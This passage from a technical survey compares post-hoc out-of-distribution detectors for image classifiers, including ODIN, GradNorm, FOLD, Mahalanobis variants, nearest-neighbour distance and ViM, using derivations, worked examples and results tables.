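Networks usually standardise their input pixels too, with a stored mean and standard deviation for each colour. IN-DMS, IN-DMS-AOS and IN-DSS apply the first three formulas to those pixels, so they do not depend on the network.

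One weakness of the formulas is that the stored statistics describe the whole training set, so a single familiar image, such as a dark photograph, can differ a lot from the average.

### How the eighteen indicators compare

These make 18 indicators together with MSP, entropy, a softmax score at temperature 1,000 (T1000) and ODIN (described below). Begon and Geurts tested them on three architectures (ResNet-50, WideResNet and DenseNet-121) and three ID datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet). They trained each CIFAR network three times and used existing networks for ImageNet. The OOD sets were Gaussian noise, house numbers (SVHN), handwritten digits (MNIST), images of clothes in the same greyscale format as MNIST (Fashion-MNIST), Tiny ImageNet and scene photographs (LSUN). When ImageNet was the ID dataset, they replaced Tiny ImageNet with the two CIFAR datasets.

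For each OOD set, they ranked 20 methods by AUROC: the indicators, a sum of indicators and a supervised detector trained on OOD examples. The table gives each method's average rank over OOD sets and architectures.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 10.8 | 11.2 | 12.5 |
| Entropy | 9.5 | 11.3 | 9.0 |
| T1000 | 8.1 | 7.4 | 9.8 |
| ODIN | 8.7 | 6.9 | 4.3 |
| NORM | 15.2 | 15.0 | 15.6 |
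| ACT | 7.3 | 7.3 | 9.8 |
| PROJ | 7.0 | 8.5 | 9.6 |
| ANG | 7.2 | 7.7 | 10.2 |
| ANG++ | 9.8 | 7.9 | 4.3 |
| DMS | 12.5 | 14.0 | 10.4 |
| DSS | 12.0 | 15.5 | 9.1 |
| Sum of indicators | 4.7 | 5.2 | 4.7 |

No indicator is best everywhere. ACT, PROJ, ANG and T1000 perform similarly on the CIFAR datasets, as expected, since all four are closely related to the top logit. NORM performs poorly throughout. With a DenseNet-121 trained on CIFAR-10, its AUROC on Tiny ImageNet was 46.8%, slightly worse than guessing. With a ResNet-50, its AUROC on noise had a standard deviation of 33 points across three training runs. Begon and Geurts had expected NORM to be insufficient because a long feature vector can raise every logit at once.

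ANG++ did very well on ImageNet, but this result may not generalise. With a ResNet-50, it scored 94.5% on CIFAR-10 images, against 81.6% for MSP. Those images are 32 pixels wide and had to be enlarged sevenfold, and Begon and Geurts acknowledge that resizing artefacts may help detection. On LSUN, the only OOD set of full-size photographs, ANG++ scored 75.0% and MSP 75.7%.

The batch-normalisation indicators vary even more from one OOD set to the next. These are AUROC figures, in per cent, for a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10:

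| | Noise | House numbers | MNIST | Tiny ImageNet | LSUN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 89.3 | 91.9 | 90.8 | 87.1 | 90.1 |
| ANG | 91.8 | 93.4 | 94.2 | 88.4 | 92.0 |
| IN-DMS-AOS | 52.8 | 30.4 | 99.7 | 52.6 | 54.9 |
| DMS | 100.0 | 80.3 | 94.0 | 34.2 | 22.7 |
| DSS-EXT | 98.2 | 97.7 | 66.9 | 66.8 | 62.9 |
| Sum of indicators | 97.8 | 97.8 | 96.5 | 88.9 | 91.6 |

The pixel statistics are enough to detect MNIST's white digits on black, but not the Gaussian noise, whose brightness and contrast are close to those of ordinary photographs. Indicators that use all the batch-normalisation layers detect the noise almost perfectly, because convolutions combine neighbouring pixels and colours, and the noise lacks the usual relationships between them. But no batch-normalisation indicator works well on Tiny ImageNet or LSUN, which contain ordinary photographs.

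An AUROC of 22.7% means LSUN images usually have a lower DMS than familiar images. Flipping the sign would give 77.3%, but an operator without OOD examples would have no reason to flip it. The right sign can also depend on the architecture. With CIFAR-100 as ID and house numbers as OOD, DSS scored 94.9% on the WideResNet and 4.6% on the ResNet-50.

Begon and Geurts also tested a harder case by training a ResNet-50 on half the classes of CIFAR-10 and using the other half as OOD data. MSP scored 77.8% with one half as ID data and 87.6% with the other, compared with 76.8% and 87.3% for ANG and 74.5% and 83.4% for ANG++. DMS scored well below 50% both times. Feature geometry therefore gives no improvement over the simplest softmax score when OOD images come from the same source as the training data.

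The amount of training also matters. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, T1000's AUROC on Tiny ImageNet was 77.5% when the network had reached 75% training accuracy, 90.2% at 97.5%, and 88.7% at the end of training. On noise, it peaked at 97.3% and then fell to 83.2%. Late in training, accuracy hardly changes and the network mostly becomes more confident, which moves OOD inputs away from the decision boundaries too. This overconfidence did not affect the batch-normalisation indicators. Comparisons between different networks can hide such effects, so *One Model, Many Behaviors* fixes the architecture and the ID dataset and varies only how the network was trained.

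### Summing the indicators and choosing a threshold

With labelled ID and OOD data, an operator could fit a model that combines the indicators. Without data, Begon and Geurts simply add them, after rescaling each one so that those with large values don't dominate:

1C-Sum = Σᵢ (hᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Here hᵢ is the value of indicator i, and μᵢ and σᵢ are its mean and standard deviation on images of uniform random noise, which anyone can generate. The sum includes 14 of the 18 indicators. It omits the three pixel indicators, which work poorly on noise, and ODIN, which is slow.

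In the ranking, 1C-Sum usually came second, behind the supervised detector. It was rarely the best on any one OOD set, and with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet it scored only 61.8% on LSUN, against 80.4% for ODIN. Its good average rank partly reflects the choice of OOD sets, several of which are easy for batch-normalisation indicators. In the test on halves of CIFAR-10, 1C-Sum scored 71.3% and 84.3%, below MSP both times. Removing the batch-normalisation indicators raised these scores to 76.2% and 87.7%.

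Scaling by noise is also crude, because it makes an indicator's weight in the sum depend on how much the indicator varies on noise, which may have little to do with how useful it is on photographs. On a DenseNet-121, the median 1C-Sum for CIFAR-10 test images was −138.5, or about ten noise standard deviations below the noise mean for each indicator.

The operator still has to choose a threshold for these indicators. On the same DenseNet-121, the middle half of ANG values was between 0.27 and 0.39 for CIFAR-10 test images and between 0.48 and 0.66 for Tiny ImageNet images. Someone with both sets of values could choose a threshold of about 0.43, but someone who knew only that ANG ranges from 0 to 1 could not. T1000 also has known bounds, but nearly all its values on both datasets fell between 0.898 and 0.900. The distribution of 1C-Sum depends on the network, so a threshold that works for one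 network may not work for another. Begon and Geurts suggest that if OOD inputs keep coming from one stable source and have very different indicator values, the operator could look for two clusters in the unlabelled stream and put the threshold between them.

### ODIN

ODIN combines a softmax at high temperature with a small change to the input. The method from *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* has four steps:

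1. Run the image x through the network and compute S(x), the largest softmax probability at a temperature such as 1,000.
2. Run a backward pass to find the slope of log S(x) with respect to every pixel value.
3. Shift every pixel value by the same small amount ε in the direction that increases S: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log S(x)).
4. Run x′ through the network and use −S(x′) as the indicator.

The change makes the network more confident in its original prediction, the opposite of an adversarial perturbation, which is a small modification designed to make a network give the wrong answer. To first order, log S increases by ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. The paper found that this sum tends to be larger for ID images than for OOD images with the same softmax score, so the change raises the network's confidence on both but more on ID images, which widens the gap between them.

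The slopes depend on how each pixel affects the logits through every layer, so computing them requires the backward pass in step 2. The detector also needs a second forward pass in step 4. T1000 is the same score without the perturbation and needs neither pass.

In the original experiments, a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 accepted 34.7% of cropped Tiny ImageNet images with MSP and 4.3% with ODIN, at a threshold that accepted 95% of ID images. AUROC rose from 95.3% to 99.1%. On a Wide ResNet, it rose only from 92.9% to 94.2%. When the ID and OOD images were different classes of CIFAR-100, a DenseNet's AUROC rose only from 76.6% to 77.8%.

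These experiments chose ε and T using 1,000 images from each OOD test set. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) notes that this gives a separate ε for every OOD dataset, and changes the search for ε so that it needs no OOD data. The original ODIN paper reports that the choice of OOD images for tuning hardly matters, but *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) found that, for detectors more generally, performance can vary significantly with the dataset used for tuning.

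Begon and Geurts fixed ε at 0.0008 for every test. ODIN clearly beat T1000 on ImageNet but did no better on the harder CIFAR tests. With a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN scored 87.2% on Tiny ImageNet and T1000 scored 88.7%. However, the formula in Begon and Geurts moves the pixels in the direction that raises the loss, and their supplement describes the perturbation as lowering confidence. If their code matches the formula, these results come from perturbing the inputs in the opposite direction to the original method.

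### GradNorm

*On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (Huang, Geng and Li, 2021) uses the size of a gradient as the indicator. The correct class is unknown, so the paper's method, GradNorm, measures the loss against a target that gives every class the same probability. The network's prediction for an ID input usually has one dominant class and is far from this target, so the gradient should be large. This reverses the usual expectation that ID inputs produce small gradients, because the target is deliberately wrong.

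GradNorm sums the absolute values of the gradient over the weights of the last layer. The slope of the loss with respect to logit zₖ is pₖ − 1/K. Each weight connects one feature uᵢ to one logit zₖ, so its slope is uᵢ(pₖ − 1/K). Summing the absolute values over all pairs gives

Σᵢ Σₖ |uᵢ (pₖ − 1/K)| = (Σᵢ |uᵢ|) · (Σₖ |pₖ − 1/K|)

The GradNorm indicator is minus the product of two factors. The first is the size of the feature vector, and the second measures how far the softmax output is from uniform. Both are available after the forward pass, so the detector needs no backward pass. *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* (2022) notes that the second factor is, up to a constant factor, the total variation distance, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. If only the top class has a probability above 1/K, this factor equals 2(maxₖ pₖ − 1/K) and ranks inputs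 exactly as MSP does.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on a ResNetv2-101 trained on ImageNet. The OOD data were photographs of plants and animals, two sets of scenes, and textures. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted.

| Average over four OOD sets (%) | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature size alone | 74.7 | 71.0 |
| Distance from uniform alone | 81.7 | 73.2 |
| GradNorm (their product) | 86.3 | 54.7 |
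| Gradient of all weights | 81.1 | 69.4 |
| Energy | 82.7 | 71.0 |

The product is clearly better than either factor, so the two contain different information. The last layer's gradient also works better than the whole network's, which would need a full backward pass. GradNorm's advantage therefore seems to come from combining feature size with the softmax output, and has little to do with information that only a gradient can provide.

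The same algebra explains why the target matters. If the target is the predicted class, the gradient's size is the feature size multiplied by 2(1 − maxₖ pₖ). ID inputs tend to have larger features, which increase the product, and higher confidence, which reduces it, so the two effects partly cancel. On one of the scene datasets, this version accepted 48 percentage points more OOD inputs than GradNorm did.

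GradNorm depends on feature size being informative, and Begon and Geurts's results for NORM show that in some networks it is not. Huang and colleagues themselves found that GradNorm performed worse on larger models. Its AUROC was 84.6% for an ImageNet ResNetv2-101 of normal width and 78.9% for one three times as wide.

### FOLD

A gradient is a slope, and curvature is how fast the slope changes. Park, Jung and colleagues examine curvature in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) because they hypothesise that ID inputs lie in flatter regions of the loss than OOD inputs. The Hessian is the matrix of all second derivatives of the loss. Its largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the sharpest direction, and its trace is the sum of the curvatures over all directions.

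They measured both for networks in the OpenOOD settings. The table gives averages for the ID, near-OOD and far-OOD inputs, in that order. The second column uses the Hessian with respect to all the network's weights, and the third with respect to only the penultimate features.

| | Largest eigenvalue, all weights | Trace, features only |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 203 / 1,228 / 3,417 | 0.16 / 1.18 / 1.36 |
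| CIFAR-100 | 317 / 682 / 2,348 | 0.55 / 1.39 / 1.26 |
| ImageNet-1K | 702 / 1,171 / 1,972 | 0.65 / 1.08 / 1.50 |

Curvature is lowest on ID data in every case. Park and colleagues say that it rises steadily as inputs become less familiar, but on CIFAR-100 the average feature trace is higher for near-OOD inputs than for far-OOD inputs.

### Deriving the FOLD score

The Hessian for all the weights is far too expensive to compute for each input, so FOLD uses the one for the features. It starts from the function

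L = log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

which is the negative of the energy score. The training loss is L minus the correct logit. Subtracting a logit changes the slope but not the curvature, so the curvature of L equals the curvature of the training loss in feature space, whatever the correct class is.

The first derivative of L with respect to zₖ is pₖ. The second derivative is pₖ − pₖ² for a logit with itself and −pⱼpₖ for two different logits. The logits are linear in u, so the Hessian with respect to the features follows from the chain rule:

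H = Σₖ pₖ wₖwₖᵀ − w̄w̄ᵀ, where w̄ = Σₖ pₖwₖ

The trace of wₖwₖᵀ is ‖wₖ‖², which gives the score:

FOLD = Σₖ pₖ‖wₖ‖² − ‖w̄‖²

This is the variance of the classes' weight vectors, with each class weighted by its probability. It is zero when one class has all the probability and large when the probability is spread over classes whose weight vectors are far apart.

The distance between weight vectors matters for images that fit two similar classes. Suppose a network gives 50% each to huskies and malamutes, whose weight vectors have length 1 and a cosine of 0.8. FOLD is then 0.1. If it gives 50% each to huskies and trucks, whose weight vectors have a cosine of −0.2, FOLD is 0.6. MSP and entropy are the same in both cases.

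Park and colleagues tested this by comparing FOLD with the trace of the Hessian for the logits, 1 − Σₖ pₖ², which ignores the weight vectors. They normalised both as described below. AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 92.5% for both, but using the weight vectors raised it from 81.3% to 81.9% on CIFAR-100, from 86.4% to 88.7% on ImageNet-200 and from 84.1% to 85.7% on ImageNet-1K. The advantage thus appears mainly with many classes, some of which are bound to be similar.

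They also prove that the expected trace is lower on ID data in a simplified case with two classes and normally distributed features. The theorem assumes that OOD features are, on average, no farther from the decision boundary than ID features. This nearly assumes the conclusion, because curvature in a two-class model falls with distance from the boundary. The theorem does not cover OOD inputs that the model classifies with high confidence, which are the hardest to detect.

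### Partial normalisation

Long feature vectors are a problem for FOLD. As ‖u‖ grows, the logits grow with it, the softmax approaches 100% for one class, and the curvature approaches zero. An OOD input with a long feature vector can therefore look as flat as a familiar one. FOLD reduces this effect by dividing the features by a power of their length before computing the logits:

ũ = u / ‖u‖^α, with α between 0 and 1

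With α = 0.5, a vector of length 16 shrinks to length 4. With α = 1, every vector has length 1 and only its direction remains. Partial normalisation works like a temperature that is higher for inputs with longer feature vectors.

The best α was close to 1 on CIFAR-10 and about 0.2 on ImageNet. Park and colleagues also applied the normalisation to other scores, which makes it possible to separate its effect from that of curvature. These are average AUROC figures, in per cent:

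| | No normalisation | Partial | Full (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, MSP | 89.8 | 91.9 | 92.0 |
| CIFAR-10, FOLD | 89.7 | 92.4 | 92.5 |
| ImageNet-200, MSP | 87.4 | 88.3 | 87.7 |
| ImageNet-200, FOLD | 87.8 | 88.7 | 62.2 |

FOLD does no better than MSP on CIFAR-10 when the features are not normalised. Normalising them brings MSP within half a point of FOLD on both datasets. Most of FOLD's improvement over plain MSP in these two settings therefore comes from rescaling the features, and only a little from curvature.

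Full normalisation, which scales every feature vector to length 1, makes FOLD perform very poorly on ImageNet-200. Park and colleagues attribute this to the loss of useful information about the vector's length. That can't be the whole explanation, because MSP loses the same information and still scores 87.7%. Another likely reason is that the shortened vectors produce small logits, which spread the probability almost evenly over 200 classes. FOLD is then close to the variance of all the weight vectors, which is the same for every input. The variance of the measured FOLD scores collapsed under full normalisation, which is consistent with this explanation.

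Choosing α also requires images, so in practice FOLD needs more than the weights. The standard version uses OOD validation images. AutoFOLD instead uses labelled ID images, 1,000 for the CIFAR datasets and 5,000 for ImageNet. It makes an artificial OOD example from each image by removing the logit of the correct class, as if the network had never learned that class, then selects the α that best separates the originals from the altered copies. On CIFAR-10, AutoFOLD matched the AUROC of tuning on OOD images. Its AUROC was 0.3 points lower on ImageNet-200, 1.4 lower on ImageNet-1K and 2.2 lower on CIFAR-100, where its 79.8% was only 1.2 points above plain MSP.

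## Distances from stored training features

AutoFOLD uses a few thousand labelled images to choose a single number. An operator with the whole training set can store much more, such as where the penultimate-layer features of the training images lie. A detector can then measure how far each new input's features are from that region.

### The Mahalanobis detector

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, described the features of each class with a Gaussian distribution. Setup takes three steps:

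1. Run the training images through the finished network and record each feature vector u.
2. Average the vectors of each class k to get the class mean μₖ.
3. Subtract from every vector the mean of its own class, and compute one covariance matrix Σ from all these differences together.

The squared Mahalanobis distance from a new input to class k is

Mₖ(u) = (u − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (u − μₖ)

and the indicator (often abbreviated MDS) is the smallest Mₖ(u) over all classes.

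The inverse covariance matrix Σ⁻¹ scales each deviation relative to how much the training features vary in that direction. For example, if two uncorrelated features have variances 4 and 0.25 and a class has mean (0, 0), the points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are at the same Euclidean distance from the mean. Their squared Mahalanobis distances, however, are 2²/4 = 1 and 2²/0.25 = 16. The first point is one standard deviation from the mean, which is unremarkable, while the second is four standard deviations away.

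All classes share one covariance matrix because each class has too little data for its own. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 penultimate features, but an ImageNet class has only about 1,200 training images, so a matrix estimated from one class would have no inverse. Even the shared matrix can cause numerical errors when inverted if the features hardly vary in some directions, so *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) first adds 0.00001 to every variance.

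The detector has to store the class means and the inverse covariance matrix, and computing the means requires labels. But it has nothing to tune, as *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) notes in a comparison of what detectors need.

Lee and colleagues justify the Gaussian model by its connection to the softmax. If every class has Gaussian features with the same covariance, the class probabilities given u have exactly the form of a softmax over linear logits. They infer that a softmax classifier's features might be Gaussian, but the converse does not hold, since other distributions also lead to softmax probabilities. To support the model experimentally, they show that assigning each image to the class with the smallest Mₖ was about as accurate as using the softmax classifier. This suggests that the class means are well placed, but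 it is weaker evidence about the outer regions of each class, which matter most for detection.

For a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, with images of house numbers as OOD data, the distance reached an AUROC of 93.9%, compared with 89.9% for MSP. Perturbing the input as ODIN does raised the distance's AUROC to 98.3%. Also combining distances from several layers gave the paper's best result, 99.1%, but most later work uses only the penultimate features.

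### Relative Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis detector does much worse on near-OOD inputs. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021), Ren, Fort and colleagues traced the problem to how the distance adds up. Along the eigenvectors of Σ, which are uncorrelated directions in feature space, the distance is a plain sum

M(u) = Σ_d l_d² / λ_d

where l_d is the deviation in direction d and λ_d is the variance there. Each term averages about 1 on training data, however useful or useless its direction is for detection. On a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 images were clearly farther out than familiar ones in the 120 directions with the largest variance. In the remaining directions the two groups had similar distances. Those directions still made up a large part of the total and obscured the difference, leaving an AUROC of 75%.

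Relative Mahalanobis distance (RMDS) subtracts a background distance M₀, which comes from a single Gaussian fitted to all training features without regard to class:

indicator = minₖ Mₖ(u) − M₀(u)

Suppose two equally common classes have means (−4, 0) and (4, 0), and each has variance 4 in the first direction and 0.25 in the second. The background Gaussian has mean (0, 0). Its variance in the first direction is 4 + 4² = 20, because it includes the spread between the classes. Its variance in the second direction is still 0.25, because the class means coincide there.

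| Input | Nearest class | Background | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, at (4, 1.25) | 6.25 | 7.05 | −0.8 |
| OOD, at (0, 0) | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The plain distance ranks the familiar input as more unusual because it deviates in the second direction, which is unrelated to class. The subtraction cancels that deviation and leaves the first direction, where the OOD input lies halfway between the classes.

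The difference is also a likelihood ratio between the class model and the background model. It has the same form as Begon and Geurts's ideal indicator, but uses the background Gaussian in place of the unknown OOD density. The Gaussian is a reasonable guess at that density for OOD inputs that resemble the training data in general but fit none of its classes.

Ren and colleagues report these AUROC figures, in per cent:

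| Network | ID and OOD data | MDS | RMDS | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 74.9 | 81.0 | 80.1 |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 88.5 | 89.7 | 89.3 |
| Small convolutional network | Genomic sequences | 53.1 | 69.0 | 66.5 |
| Vision transformer, pre-trained only | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 67.2 | 79.9 | – |
| Vision transformer, fine-tuned | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 94.4 | 93.1 | 92.3 |

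The method improves greatly on plain Mahalanobis in three of the five rows, but on the networks trained from scratch it scores only slightly above MSP. It does not improve on plain Mahalanobis for the transformer after fine-tuning (further training on the ID classes). Ren and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuning removes most of the features that do not distinguish classes, leaving little to subtract.

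RMDS was also more stable during training. On the genomic sequences, plain Mahalanobis's AUROC fell from 66% early in training to 53% at the end, although the classifier's test accuracy rose from 82% to 86%. The AUROC of RMDS rose with the accuracy and then levelled off.

RMDS stores one more mean and one more covariance matrix. It treats deviations shared by all classes as uninformative, which can fail badly. In the two-class example, an input at (4, 5) is ten standard deviations from the nearest mean, with a squared distance of 100, yet its relative distance is −0.8, the same as the familiar input's. Results in *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) fit this pattern. For an ImageNet ResNet-50 at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, RMDS did better than plain Mahalanobis on the near-OOD set NINCO, accepting 58.2% of its images against 69.9%. But RMDS did worse on average over five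 OOD sets, including far-OOD ones such as textures, accepting 62.5% against 49.5%.

### Uneven feature lengths

The performance of plain Mahalanobis also varies greatly between networks. Müller and Hein compare two transformers pre-trained on a larger version of ImageNet. A SwinV2-B classified ImageNet images with 87.1% accuracy, but the Mahalanobis detector accepted 58.2% of NINCO images when applied to it. A ViT-B/16 trained with the "augreg" recipe (named for augmentation and regularisation) was less accurate, at 84.5%, but the detector accepted only 31.3% of NINCO images.

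Müller and Hein's explanation is that the features of many networks are far from Gaussian, which is clearest in the length of the feature vector. The squared length of a Gaussian vector is a sum of many terms, whose fluctuations largely average out. With 1,024 independent features of mean zero and equal variance, the length would vary by only about 2%. When they drew samples from the Gaussians fitted to the SwinV2-B's features, the lengths fell in similarly narrow ranges, but the lengths of the real training features varied far more, both within and between classes.

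Two further checks support this finding. Quantile–quantile plots, which compare the spread of real values with that of a Gaussian, showed many more extreme values than a Gaussian would produce. The second check measured how far each class's covariance deviates from the shared one, with a score of 0.26 for the SwinV2-B and 0.05 for the augreg transformer, whose feature lengths were also roughly as expected.

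These violations matter because the indicator ends up measuring the length of the feature vector. On the SwinV2-B, it was high for long vectors and low for short ones, whether or not the image was familiar. Classes differ in average length, so an unfamiliar image with weak activations can land near a class whose mean is short. Plain images, such as a black or single-coloured square, tend to produce weak activations. The detector accepted at least 10% of the images as familiar in 10 of 17 simple synthetic tests of this kind on the SwinV2-B, and in 14 of them on a CLIP-based transformer.

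The remedy is to divide every feature vector by its length, û = u/‖u‖, before computing the means, the covariance matrix and the distance. Müller and Hein call the result Mahalanobis++ (here MDS++) and the relative version RMDS++. Neither requires more storage or adds a setting. Normalisation cut the deviation score of the SwinV2-B from 0.26 to 0.12 and reduced the number of failed synthetic tests to zero on both networks. It also spread false alarms more evenly across classes. The 5% of familiar test images that the detector rejected came from 634 of the thousand classes before normalisation and 728 after. With an equal error rate in every class, they would have come from about 920 classes, so the shared covariance still fits some classes better than others.

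Across 44 ImageNet models, the average share of OOD inputs accepted changed as follows, in per cent:

| | Five OOD sets | NINCO only |
|---|---|---|
| MDS | 42.5 | 53.8 |
| MDS++ | 34.9 | 42.9 |
| RMDS | 41.8 | 49.2 |
| RMDS++ | 38.9 | 43.2 |

After normalisation, subtracting the background distance, as RMDS does, no longer helps on average, even on NINCO. RMDS may therefore have been correcting partly for the effect of feature length. NINCO is the cleaner test because most of the other OOD sets contain some images of ImageNet classes, as Müller and Hein note.

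MDS++ improved on MDS for 41 of the 44 models. Two of the exceptions were augreg transformers, which had no length problem to correct. For one of these, the ViT-B/16, the share of out-of-distribution inputs accepted over the five sets rose from 25.7% to 28.3%. The third exception was the ResNet-50, for which the average share rose from 49.5% to 52.0%, although it fell from 69.9% to 61.0% on NINCO. Normalisation is useful when feature length is mostly a nuisance, but on these networks length apparently carried some useful information.

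Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, make the correction adjustable by dividing by ‖u‖^β, the same operation as FOLD's partial normalisation. Setting β to 0 gives plain Mahalanobis, and setting it to 1 gives MDS++. They choose β from the ID features alone, based on how variance is distributed within classes and how many dimensions the features occupy locally, which typically did better than a fixed β. They also found that changes in pre-training data and fine-tuning can shift Mahalanobis results substantially, so a good result on one network does not guarantee a good result on another.

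### Distance to the k-th nearest neighbour

A detector can avoid the Gaussian assumption by storing the training features. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) divide each training feature vector by its length and store the result. For a new input, they normalise the features the same way, compute the Euclidean distance to every stored vector, sort the distances, and use the k-th smallest as the indicator. The method needs no labels or matrix inversion.

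Normalising the feature vectors to unit length before measuring distances is essential. Suppose a familiar input and its nearest training vectors all have length 10, and the input has a cosine of 0.6 with each of those vectors. An unfamiliar input has length 4 and a cosine of 0.5 with the same vectors. The distances are 8.9 for the familiar input and 8.7 for the unfamiliar one, so the unfamiliar input is closer. After normalisation, the distances are 0.89 and 1.0, and the familiar input is closer. On an ImageNet network, the share of OOD images accepted fell by 61 percentage points with normalisation.

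The choice of k determines how local the measurement is. With k = 1, a single stray training image can make an unfamiliar input look familiar. With a larger k, an input looks familiar only if several training images are similar to it. Sun and colleagues tried values from 1 to 5,000 on validation data and chose 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. The ImageNet value is nearly the number of training images in a class, so the distance measured there is roughly the radius around the input that contains as many images as a whole class.

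Storing every feature vector takes a lot of memory, but a random sample works almost as well. With 1% of ImageNet, the best k fell from 1,000 to 10, in proportion to the sample. Density estimation explains this. For n stored vectors on a unit sphere in m dimensions, the density of training data around an input is roughly proportional to

k / (n · r^(m−1))

where r is the distance to the k-th neighbour. Scaling k and n together leaves the estimate about the same. *MahaVar* (2026) uses a 1% sample in all its nearest-neighbour tests, with k as low as 1 for CIFAR-100. *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (2026) instead stores the features at reduced numerical precision, and suggests sampling or approximate search for larger datasets.

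The table gives AUROC, in per cent, for ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet. The network in the last row had contrastive training, which pulls the features of same-class images together and pushes those of different classes apart.

| | Plants | Scenes (SUN) | Scenes (Places) | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 87.7 | 80.9 | 79.8 | 79.6 | 82.0 |
| Energy | 90.0 | 85.9 | 82.9 | 86.0 | 86.2 |
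| Nearest neighbours, all features | 85.9 | 80.1 | 74.1 | 97.4 | 84.4 |
| Nearest neighbours, 1% of features | 86.2 | 80.1 | 74.9 | 97.2 | 84.6 |
| Nearest neighbours, contrastive network | 94.9 | 88.6 | 84.7 | 95.4 | 90.9 |

On the ordinary network, the method beats MSP only on textures. The strong results the paper emphasises come from contrastive training, which an operator cannot add to a finished network.

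It is also unclear how much the nearest-neighbour detector gains from dropping the Gaussian assumption. Sun and colleagues ran a statistical test that rejected normality for the features of every class, but with enough data such a test rejects normality even when the departure is too small to matter. On their contrastive ImageNet network, the nearest-neighbour detector accepted 38% of OOD images, while SSD+, a Mahalanobis detector for such networks, accepted 63%. Müller and Hein tested a contrastive ResNet-50 on a different group of OOD sets. Plain Mahalanobis accepted 95.5% of the OOD images, nearest neighbours accepted 47.0%, and MDS++, which is Mahalanobis with normalised features, accepted 44.5%, so normalising the features was enough to close the gap in their test.

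Sun and colleagues prove that thresholding the distance to the k-th nearest training feature matches the optimal decision under the estimated densities, provided that OOD features are equally likely anywhere outside the dense regions of training data. Near-OOD inputs violate this condition because their features cluster around the training classes and sometimes inside them, so a nearby training feature is then not evidence that an input is in-distribution.

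### ViM

Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances ignore the logits. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, combine the two sources by adding an imaginary class to the classifier, with a logit that grows as the features become less like the training features. Setup has four steps:

1. Shift the origin of feature space to a point o chosen so that the offsets bₖ disappear and each logit is simply wₖ · (u − o).
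2. Take a sample of training features, 200,000 for ImageNet, and find the D directions along which the shifted features are largest overall. These directions span the principal subspace.
3. Split each shifted vector into the part inside the subspace and the part left over, called the residual, r.
4. Compute a constant α, the average maximum logit on the training sample divided by the average length of the residual.

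For a new input, the detector computes the residual and multiplies its length by α to get a virtual logit for an imaginary class. It appends this to the real logits, applies the softmax, and uses the probability of the imaginary class as the indicator. Without α, the residual's length could be far smaller or larger than the real logits.

Taking the log-odds of that probability does not change the ranking, and gives a simpler form:

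ViM = α‖r‖ + energy

Suppose the maximum logit averages 10 on training images and the residual averages 5, so α = 2. Two inputs both have the logits (10, 2, 1), so they have the same energy, about −10, and every score in the logits section would be the same for both. One has a residual of 4 and the other has a residual of 8, which makes their virtual logits 8 and 16. The imaginary class therefore gets a probability of 12% for the first input and 99.8% for the second.

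### Features and logits catch different inputs

The *ViM* paper shows the value of combining the sources on BiT, a variant of ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet. These are AUROC figures, in per cent:

| | Information used | Textures | Plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | Probabilities | 79.8 | 87.9 |
| Energy | Logits | 81.1 | 84.5 |
| Residual alone | Features | 97.7 | 76.8 |
| Mahalanobis | Features and labels | 97.3 | 85.7 |
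| ViM | Features and logits | 98.9 | 89.3 |

Of the four OOD sets in the study, texture images had by far the longest residuals, averaging 8.2, and plant photographs had the shortest, averaging 4.7. Close-ups of textures contain patterns that move the features outside their usual subspace, but the last layer loses much of that deviation when it maps 2,048 features to a thousand logits. A photograph of an unfamiliar plant probably activates the same features as familiar plants do. It stands out only because it matches no class strongly, which shows in the logits but not in the residual. Wang, Li and colleagues make a similar argument about fine distinctions between species.

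Some of the lost information is available even without training data. Detection based on the angle between the features and the space spanned by the class weight vectors reached 95.5% on textures. ClaFR, by Wang and colleagues, uses the same space.

The contrast nearly disappeared on a vision transformer, where energy scored 93.4% on textures and the residual 92.2%. That network has 768 penultimate features and 1,000 logits, so its last layer does not have to discard any information. It had also been pre-trained on a much larger set of images. Every method averaged higher over the four OOD sets than it did on BiT, although the residual, Mahalanobis and ViM scored lower on textures.

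### What ViM stores and where it fails

ViM stores the shifted origin, the directions that define the subspace, and α. It needs training images but no labels. Wang, Li and colleagues set D to 1,000 for networks with more than 1,500 features and 512 for smaller ones, though results changed little over a wide range of values. The residual can also be used without classes. *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for networks that predict a single property of a material, drops the energy term and uses only the residual.

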